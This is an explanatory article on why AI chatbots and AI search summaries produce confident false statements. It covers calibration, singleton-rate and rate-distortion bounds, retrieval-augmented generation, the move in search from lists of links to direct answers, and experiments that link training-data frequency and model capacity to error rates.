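# Factual errors in AI-generated answers: how condensing data into a single reply produces them, and how retrieved sources reduce them

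## From lists of sources to a single generated answer

Chatbots and AI search summaries answer a question with one passage of prose, whereas older search engines returned a list of web pages. The passage comes from a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Some of its statements are false, and they read as smoothly as the true ones.

For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer on 11 November 2025, and none searched the web first. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude's answer was "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials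 do not match, described as trading on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The Production Guild of Great Britain is a real organisation with those initials. A careful human assistant who had never heard of it would have said so, or asked where the letters came from.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this one comes next. The software picks one, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The loop ends when the pick is a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

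p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". To take invented numbers: suppose that after "PGGB stands for" a model gives "Perfect" a probability of 0.2, then "Guard" 0.3 and "Group" 0.5 once the earlier words are in place. The three words together have a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. Each factor measures how well a word fits what comes before it. There is no separate factor for truth, although a fact that the training text repeats often will usually come out with a high probability.

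The random draw is one reason the same question can get different answers. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that developers set in two rounds of training. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. The text shows how people write but, as OpenAI points out, has no labels for true and false. The result is something like a very strong autocomplete. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…", which the model will complete with correct spelling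 but possibly a made-up date if his birthday is missing from the training text.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it learns to answer questions. Without this training, the model might respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers also use this stage to reduce false answers, with partial success.

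After that, the weights don't change. When a model has only its weights to draw facts from, it produces a closed-book answer, as in all three PGGB replies. For a grounded answer, the system gives the model documents, usually search results, along with the question, and the model writes from those. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. With the Guild's home page in its input, a model needs to do little more than copy the name. Some chatbots switch between the two modes, searching only for some questions.

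### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

The word "hallucination" covers two different faults. OpenAI uses it for plausible statements that are false, such as a wrong birthday. Researchers who work on summaries and grounded answers also use it for statements that the source does not support. If a museum's web page gives only an address, a summary that adds that the museum opens at nine contains a hallucination in this second sense, even if the museum does open at nine. Conversely, a summary that faithfully repeats a wrong opening time from the page is supported by its source but still false. A hallucination percentage therefore means little unless readers know whether the statements were checked against the world or against the source. Long replies that make several vague claims are hard to score either way.

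A reply can be right, wrong or an abstention, which declines to answer with something like "I don't know" or "Where did you come across PGGB?" Abstaining well does not require much knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language. A model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is, which is harder.

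A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the forecaster's average prediction should match the share of days on which it rains. A stricter test, which they take from the statistician Dawid, checks each forecast level separately, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A forecaster can pass both tests and still be uninformative, for example by giving the yearly average chance of rain every morning, which doesn't help anyone plan for a particular day.

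### How search engines came to answer questions

For most of the web's history, a search engine gave readers a list of links, and they had to find the answer in the pages themselves. The engine indexed pages, retrieved those that matched a query and scored them for relevance. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes this design as fundamentally unchanged in decades. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2023) divides a search into four steps: formulating a query, selecting sources, interacting with them, and synthesising what they contain. A ranked list helps mainly with selecting and interacting, so the synthesis was left to the reader.

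Search companies gradually took over that work. Google built panels of facts from its Knowledge Graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, but the panels could cover only what the database held. Featured snippets, which are boxes at the top of the results with a short extract from a web page, could cover more. As Google explained in 2018, they reverse the usual format by putting the page's text ahead of its link. According to Google's help page, they appear where a short piece of a website seems likely to be enough. *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (Wu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020), a controlled eye-tracking study, found that answer boxes reduced users' effort and raised their satisfaction.

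The words in a snippet still came from an existing page that the reader could open, but this didn't guarantee a good answer. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) describes how Google responded in 2021 to the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a snippet at the top of the page naming Kannada, a language with around 40 million speakers. A good reply would have challenged the premise that one language is the ugliest.

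Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein named the trade-off in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021). They wrote that search engines began by compiling sources that matched a query and evolved into a kind of "oracle machinery" that recommends a single source or gives an answer extracted from it. Users appear to prefer this, though Potthast and his co-authors thought the drawbacks were greater than they first seem. Readers get an answer faster, but they see fewer alternatives and are more likely to come away with an error.

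An extracted answer can only repeat a passage that somebody has already written. Metzler and colleagues, all at Google Research, proposed removing both that limit and the index by having one model absorb the whole collection of documents. Training the model would replace indexing, and running it would replace retrieval and ranking. It would answer a question with a finished response that combined many documents and referred to evidence for each assertion, as a proper Wikipedia entry does. They acknowledged that this was far off. They called the language models of 2021 "dilettantes", prone to hallucinating and unable to point to the documents behind what they produced. They proposed a research programme to change that, with a disclaimer that it was not a roadmap for a Google product.

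Shah and Bender replied that the goal was wrong as well as distant. People search to look things up, but also to explore a subject and learn what to ask. A tenant who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" will find pages from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. A list of results shows the tenant this range of sources, which a synthesised paragraph conceals. Similarly, a patient who wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse may not realise that the right number depends on the hospital or insurer. The patient might notice this from the organisations' names in search results, but a generated reply would probably give just one number. Shah and Bender added that a direct answer seems final, and that the generated text may be untrue.

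They argued from how language models work and had no tests of such a system to draw on. Part of their argument is now out of date. For instance, they held that the design of language models ruled out arithmetic, which current models do well. The eviction example holds up better because it does not depend on a technical weakness. Even if every sentence in the paragraph were true, readers would not see the range of sources behind it.

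According to Gienapp and colleagues, the first public prototypes were You.com's chatbot and Neeva AI, followed closely by Microsoft's Bing Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and Baidu's Ernie. Google added generated summaries to its main results in stages. It started with an opt-in experiment in May 2023 and, as Search Engine Land reported, began testing them on a subset of ordinary users in March 2024. It launched them in the US that May as AI Overviews. In the company's announcement, *Generative AI in Search*, Reid (2024) invited people to "let Google do the searching for you".

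Gienapp and colleagues count such systems as a fourth generation of web search, in which the machine, rather than the reader, condenses the sources. They describe a search engine as ranking a finite collection of existing documents, and a language model as in effect ranking every text that anyone could write. Only a very small part of those texts is accurate. Although a list of links can also lead a reader to a page with a mistake in it, a generated answer can contain a mistake that appears on no page.

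### The blurry JPEG

The best-known popular account of these errors appeared in *The New Yorker* in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), begins with a photocopying error. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three were labelled 14.13. The company called in the computer scientist David Kriesel to investigate. To save space, the Xerox machine compressed each scanned page by storing regions that looked alike only once, and it had treated the three labels as alike. Because the copied figures were legible, they gave no warning of the error, as a blurred printout would have.

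Compression of this sort is lossy. It discards detail and restores only an approximation of the original, whereas lossless compression, used in zip files, restores the original exactly. Chiang asks the reader to imagine storing all the text on the web on a server with one per cent of the space needed. Text compressed losslessly would not fit. A lossy program could keep the statistical regularities of the text and discard the exact wording. Nobody could then find an exact quotation on the server, but an interface could answer questions with the gist of the text.

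Chiang proposes that ChatGPT is much like that server, a JPEG (the common lossy format for photographs) of the web's text. Readers don't notice the lost detail because the output is always grammatical. ChatGPT fills gaps by interpolation, as image software estimates a lost pixel from its neighbours. On this view, hallucinations are compression artifacts like the wrong room sizes, plausible enough that readers must check the original to catch them. If a program rebuilds text after discarding ninety-nine per cent of it, Chiang writes, one should expect much of the result to be fabricated.

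Chiang also considers a more favorable version of the analogy, in which compressing text very well requires understanding it. The best way to compress a file of a million sums, for example, is to derive the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. He doubted that language models had got that far, since GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, was right about only ten per cent of sums with five-digit numbers. He distinguishes acceptable blurriness, which is restating information in other words, from outright fabrication, and leaves open whether engineers can remove the fabrication and keep the restatement. He says the analogy would no longer apply to models whose output is as good as their input, good enough to train new models on.

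### The stages of an answer

Errors can enter a generated answer at several stages, some long before anyone asks the question. The model first has to learn a fact from text during pretraining, and the Guild's name may have appeared too rarely for that. The weights then have to store the fact alongside a vast number of others in limited space. Chiang's analogy describes this stage, and formal theories of compression make it precise. Post-training and the tests developers use to compare models affect how readily a model abstains when the fact is missing or weakly stored. The three wrong expansions of PGGB are not enough to identify which of these stages failed.

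The remaining stages come after the user asks a question. The system may run a search, which can return the right page, the wrong page or nothing useful. The model condenses the information it has, from documents or its weights, into a short reply, and can drop a qualification or conflate two sources. The system may attach citations and compare each claim with the page it cites. The reader then either accepts the reply without checking it or opens a source.

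## Why learning from text produces plausible false statements

Chatbots repeat some false statements from their training text, but a model trained only on true sentences would also make things up. Kalai and Vempala proved this for a simplified kind of training text in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to questions and abstentions in a 2025 preprint, whose final version appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. In both papers, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false about the world, and the proofs concern the model as it stands after pretraining.

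Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. People write many posts like this, so a good predictor of text has to give them a realistic share of its probability. This is useful in a phone keyboard, which can suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But when the same model generates text from these probabilities, it produces new posts about who ate what and where, and almost all of them are false. No rule separates the true ones from the rest. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning how numbers work.

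A proof of this has to show that errors follow from predicting text well, because some models never err. A program that always writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites documents from an error-free training set, but both predict text very badly.

### Judging a statement and generating one

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with what looks like an easier job, labelling statements as valid or not. In their "Is-It-Valid" (IIV) problem, half of the test statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are picked uniformly at random from all plausible errors. "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is easy to reject because spelling follows patterns, but a wrong birthday for a stranger is hard to reject.

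A language model can do this labelling without further training, since it assigns a probability p̂(x) to every text x. The rule is to label x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. The threshold is the probability that each error would have if the model generated nothing but errors, all equally often. For any model, the following then holds:

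err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the rule mislabels. V is the set of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is tiny when possible errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability that the training source gives to the same texts.

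The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the rule labels every text valid, so its mistakes there are the errors above the threshold. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the errors share half of the test equally. The model generates each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test. Above the threshold, the model therefore generates errors at least twice as often as the rule makes mistakes.

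Below the threshold, the rule rejects everything, so its mistakes there are the valid texts. Valid texts from the training source make up the other half of the test, so the probability that the source produces a text below the threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. The model's probability of generating a text from this region differs from the source's by at most δ. At most |V| texts in the region are valid, and the model generates each with probability at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. Everything else the model generates there is an error. Adding the bounds for the two regions gives the inequality.

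An invented example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the source contains only birthday statements about 1,000 people, all equally frequent, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives each a probability of 1/1,000. It has no information about the other 200 people, so it spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over their 73,000 possible birthday statements, giving each a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000. The rule's only mistakes are rejecting the 200 true birthdays among these, which make up 10% of the test, and δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 0.197. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

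A model could escape the bound only through a large δ, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. The algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose every probability above the threshold is multiplied by a factor s, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would therefore lower the loss, so any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with δ close to zero.

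Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. The preprint from OpenAI reproduces measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. However, choosing between A, B, C and D is very different from writing free text.

The same inequality applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to a body of text, including methods that don't write one word at a time.

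### Facts that appear only once

The size of err_iiv depends on the subject. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question c has a set of possible answers, and that the correct one is random and independent of the answers to other questions. Knowing Einstein's birthday therefore doesn't help predict anyone else's. They also assume that every response in the training text is either correct or an abstention.

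The key step of the proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, is to treat the answer to a question as if it were chosen at random after training. This works when the training text never answers the question, because the trained model then cannot depend on the answer. The rule has already labeled the possible answers by that point, so its expected accuracy is no better than a coin toss, whatever the labels are. So err_iiv is at least about half the probability that the source produces an answer to a question the training text left unanswered. The factor of 2 in the inequality cancels the half.

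Statisticians can estimate that probability with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species in the log. If each bird were compared with the rest of the log, only those 200 would count as new species. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore that the next bird has a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the log.

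The counterpart for training text is the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and "min" selects the question with the fewest. The term with N in it allows for bad luck in sampling.

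For birthdays in a fixed format, |E_c| is 364, so 2/|E_c| is about 0.005. If the singleton rate is 0.20 and there are a million training examples, the sampling term is 0.118 and the bound is about 0.08 − δ. With a billion examples, the sampling term is 0.005 and the bound is about 0.19 − δ. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly as high as it could be. They describe a simple, perfectly calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in the text. When the text doesn't contain an answer, the algorithm abstains as often as the text does and otherwise guesses at random. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20.

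"Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarises its result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem is narrower. Its singleton rate is the number of birthdays that appear once divided by the number of training examples, including repeats, and its error rate weights each question by how often it comes up. If 200 people's birthdays appear once each and another 800 people's appear ten times each, a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, but the singleton rate is 200/8,200, or 2.4%.

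Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not fix the problem, because a calibrated model abstains about as often as the people who wrote that text. They abstained when they lacked an answer, which has little to do with which answers the model lacks. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, however, because training text mentions nearly all of them many times, and their singleton rate is therefore about zero.

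### Errors with other causes

Invented references to books and articles do not fit this account well. Kalai and Vempala point out that publishing exists to publicise work, so a title tends to appear on the author's web page, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low. Yet models have notoriously invented references, and one court fined lawyers $5,000 over legal research that cited invented cases. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but note that it does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. They suggest that the network represents titles poorly and is less reliable than a plain database built from the same training text would be.

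Poor representation is easier to see in letter counting. For the preprint, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times in May 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and every reply was 2 or 3. Replies from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 6 and 7. Counting letters is a systematic task with nothing to memorise, but these models receive the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

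The inequality also covers such cases. If no setting of a model's weights would let it label statements well, err_iiv is high however much text it trains on. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two words before it, are a clear example. Given "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence with "He", a trigram model makes the same prediction for both, because it uses only the words "out of", though the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

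Questions unlike anything in the training text cause further errors. OpenAI's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) models what may happen then as a choice between two candidate answers. If the wrong candidate is much more frequent in the training text, its frequency can outweigh the wording of the question. Some prompts have no true continuation, such as one from Kalai and Vempala that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named…".

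Real training text also contains mistakes, which pretrained models reproduce. Post-training removes some of these mistakes, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Because the theorems assume error-free text, OpenAI expects real error rates to be higher than the bounds.

### Experiments with the singleton rate

Counting how often each fact appears in a commercial chatbot's training text is difficult, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built training sets in which they controlled the count. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution and adjusted the distribution's shape to get more or fewer "monofacts", Kalai and Vempala's word for facts that appear once.

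They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film records from the database IMDb. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and any false record counted as a hallucination. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope of one half is compatible with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased with the monofact rate.

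They then fine-tuned four small language models (two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies that gave details such as a person's birth date, home town, college and job. Monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer monofacts, the models again hallucinated less, and they also learned faster.

The theory implies that a developer can trade calibration for fewer false statements, and Miao and Kearns also tested this. They took a training set with a monofact rate of about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. In the smaller T5 model, the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed close to its earlier level, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. They argue that repetition makes the model overconfident about some true statements, so it draws less often on the uncertain remainder,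 where true and false statements look alike. This result gives a reason to question the standard practice of removing duplicates from training data.

The 40% figure is probably weak evidence about current chatbots. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to theirs, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8–10%. These are also small, old models fine-tuned on artificial biographies, so the experiments support the direction of the theory much better than they support any particular number. The checking was not fully independent either. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of the two people who devised the theory.

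Studies of models with public training data also link accuracy to how often information appears in the training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted how often the answers to test questions appeared in the training text of a small open model, nanochat. Without documents to consult, the model was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models answered more accurately about people and things that their training text mentioned more often. Both results are correlations. They suggest that accuracy rises gradually with repetition, whereas the singleton bound distinguishes only between facts that are in the training text and facts that are not.

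### Whether false statements are inevitable

Kalai and Vempala write that readers should not take their paper, despite its title, to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do claim this in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, adapting the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every possible model, at every stage of its training, as the rows of a table, and every possible question as the columns. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. A variant of the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

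Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) repeat this argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* and add another based on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a model answered yes or no to every such question and was wrong only finitely often. A programmer could then fix the wrong answers with a finite list of corrections, which would create the program Turing proved impossible. Any such model must therefore be wrong infinitely often.

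OpenAI's preprint offers a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. It describes a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and that says "I don't know" to everything else. The program can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates.

The two sides mean different things by "hallucination". For Xu and colleagues, a model hallucinates whenever its output differs from the one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination if the question has an answer. By this definition, the diagonal argument shows that the lookup table hallucinates, even though it outputs nothing false. Similarly, the models in the halting argument may answer only yes or no. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model that can consult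 outside knowledge. They have shown that no model can answer every question correctly, which is also true of people and doesn't explain why a chatbot invents a meaning for PGGB.

The diagonal argument also doesn't show how often errors occur. The questions a model gets wrong could be infinite in number and still be a vanishing share of those people ask, for instance if all of them are longer than any book. Suzuki, He and colleagues make this point in the title of their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

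The lookup table does not refute the singleton bound either, because it is badly calibrated. In the earlier example with 1,000 birthdays, suppose the model moves the 0.2 probability it had spread over guesses to "I don't know". Its error rate drops to zero, but the training source never produced that answer, so δ rises from 0 to 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. Post-training can reduce errors this way, by making the model less calibrated. The reason models keep guessing after post-training has more to do with how developers grade them.

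Giving up calibration alone does not prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, which has no questions or abstentions. They prove that any model, calibrated or not, will hallucinate with high probability if it gives some probability to statements outside its training text. More training text alone does not remove the errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The result relies on an assumption from the 2024 paper that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is close to right for lunches and birthdays, but wrong for subjects with some structure, where existing knowledge makes certain new statements much more plausible than others.

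Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop the assumption and find that singletons have a benefit. They trained models to propose both chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences, and counted a discovery when a proposal exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. A scientific discovery is a true statement that the training text does not contain, so a model that never went beyond its text would make none. The number of hallucinations per discovery depends on how likely the candidates are to be true. If each has an even chance, the model should produce about one hallucination per discovery.

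## How limited memory corrupts facts a model has seen

A model can also be wrong about a fact that appeared many times in its training text. Its weights have a fixed size and hold vocabulary, grammar and general patterns of reasoning as well as facts. If the facts need more space than is left, the model can keep only an approximate record of them, as Chiang suggested when he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG. Information theory makes this precise by measuring both the facts and the space in bits. One bit can record a choice between two equally likely options, so a random digit from 0 to 9 takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and a random birthday takes about 8.5.

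### How much fits in the weights

Counting the facts in ordinary web text is very hard, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together contain 47.6 bits of information. The biographies also named the city where each person worked, but this added no information because the employer determined the city.

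Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters (individual weights) on up to 10 million invented people. They calculated how much each model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct details. For example, each person's employer was one of 263, so a model that gave the right one a probability of 1 had stored all 8 bits of that fact, while a model that gave it 1/263 had stored nothing. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for about 290 million of the invented people, leaving aside their names. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, that is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

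In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on text with no facts or patterns, so the models could only memorise it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, which gave it 704 bits of information. The models memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so a model's file size is a poor guide to how much it can memorise.

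The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for small models that memorised random labels. All the models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The results are more consistent in showing that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

### Why rare facts get less of the space

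Under ideal conditions, a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. When they added seven junk tokens for every useful one, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge, although each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Showing each useful fact 1,000 times recovered most of the loss. Marking the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, because the models learned to favour the marked text.

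A model can also have trouble recalling a fact it has stored. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on only one wording of each biography could memorise the text word for word and still fail almost every question about the person.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give two reasons why random facts get much less memory than the parameter count suggests. Common training techniques discourage memorisation, because a model that memorises its examples tends to do worse on new ones. Patterns also take precedence over isolated facts, because a rule of grammar improves predictions in a vast number of sentences, while a stranger's birthday improves them in perhaps four. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 made-up profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of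 the time about people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters was wrong about nearly all of them, although its sentences were fluent and grammatical.

Morris and colleagues saw the same competition in real web text. Their models memorised individual passages until they were full. When trained on more text than that, they kept less about each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. Commercial models are trained on far more text than it takes to fill them. One model they mention has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has about one bit of memory for every 520 tokens.

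Estimates of a model's capacity for real facts are also lower than the one for Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

### The coverage–compression bound

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate how many errors a shortage of memory must cause. In their model there are N possible questions, each with K possible answers, and the correct answers are random and independent of one another. A learner sees the correct answers to M of the questions and keeps at most B bits of information about them. It then has to answer a question picked at random from all N, without looking anything up or abstaining. Its error rate E satisfies

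E ≥ (M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second half covers the familiar problem of missing facts, where the learner never saw the question. These questions make up a share 1 − M/N of the total, and a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

The first half covers the seen questions, which make up the share M/N. B/M is the number of bits available for each of them, and δ*(r) is the lowest error rate that any method can achieve with r bits per answer. It comes from the rate-distortion function, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1959 and which gives the fewest bits per answer that allow an error rate of D:

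R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D × log₂(K − 1)

Here h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). The first term, log₂ K, is the number of bits per answer needed for perfect recall, and the other two are the bits a learner saves by tolerating errors. It does not have to store which of its answers are wrong, which would take h(D) bits per answer, or the right answers in those places, which would take D × log₂(K − 1). δ*(r) is the smallest D for which R(D) is no more than r. It falls to zero once r reaches log₂ K.

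The proof starts from the fact that a memory of B bits carries at most B bits of information about the M answers, and nothing the learner computes from that memory can carry more. Recalling M random answers with an error rate of D takes at least M × R(D) bits. R(D) therefore cannot exceed B/M, so D cannot be lower than δ*(B/M).

Suppose there are 200 questions whose answers are single digits, so N = 200 and K = 10. The learner sees 100 of the answers and has 160 bits to store them. That is 1.6 bits per fact, but perfect recall needs 3.32. Since R(0.275) is about 1.6, the learner must get at least 27.5% of the seen facts wrong. It is wrong on 90% of the unseen half. The overall error rate is at least 0.5 × 0.275 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 59%.

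The learner could instead use its 160 bits to store 48 answers perfectly and guess the other 52, but it would then get about 47% of the seen facts wrong. A lossy record of all 100 answers does better. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists of 100 digits, or about 2³³², and the memory has only 2¹⁶⁰ possible states, so each state has to stand for roughly 2¹⁷² different lists. A good code groups similar lists together, so the list the learner reads back differs from the true one in only 27 or 28 places, though the memory doesn't record which ones.

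With the budget fixed at 160 bits, the bound changes as follows when the learner sees more of the 200 answers:

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error on seen facts | Lowest error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1% | 68% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 28% | 59% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 48% | 48% |

Each added fact makes the others less reliable, but the overall error rate falls because a poorly stored answer is still more accurate than a guess. The bound therefore gives no reason to train on less text. Wang and colleagues add that a learner could always ignore the extra facts if it were free to choose. They also show that the bound is tight, because known codes come arbitrarily close to it when the list of facts is long enough.

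### Fact-injection experiments

To look for this pattern in language models, Wang and colleagues taught them made-up facts, each linking a random string to a digit from 0 to 9. They left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Afterwards they asked the models for the digits. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got a fact wrong that it had been trained on:

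| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rise with the number of facts, and a larger adapter delays the rise. Three larger models showed the same pattern with rank-16 adapters. With 8,192 facts, Qwen3-32B was wrong 29.1% of the time, Qwen3-30B-A3B 43.1%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 33.4%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

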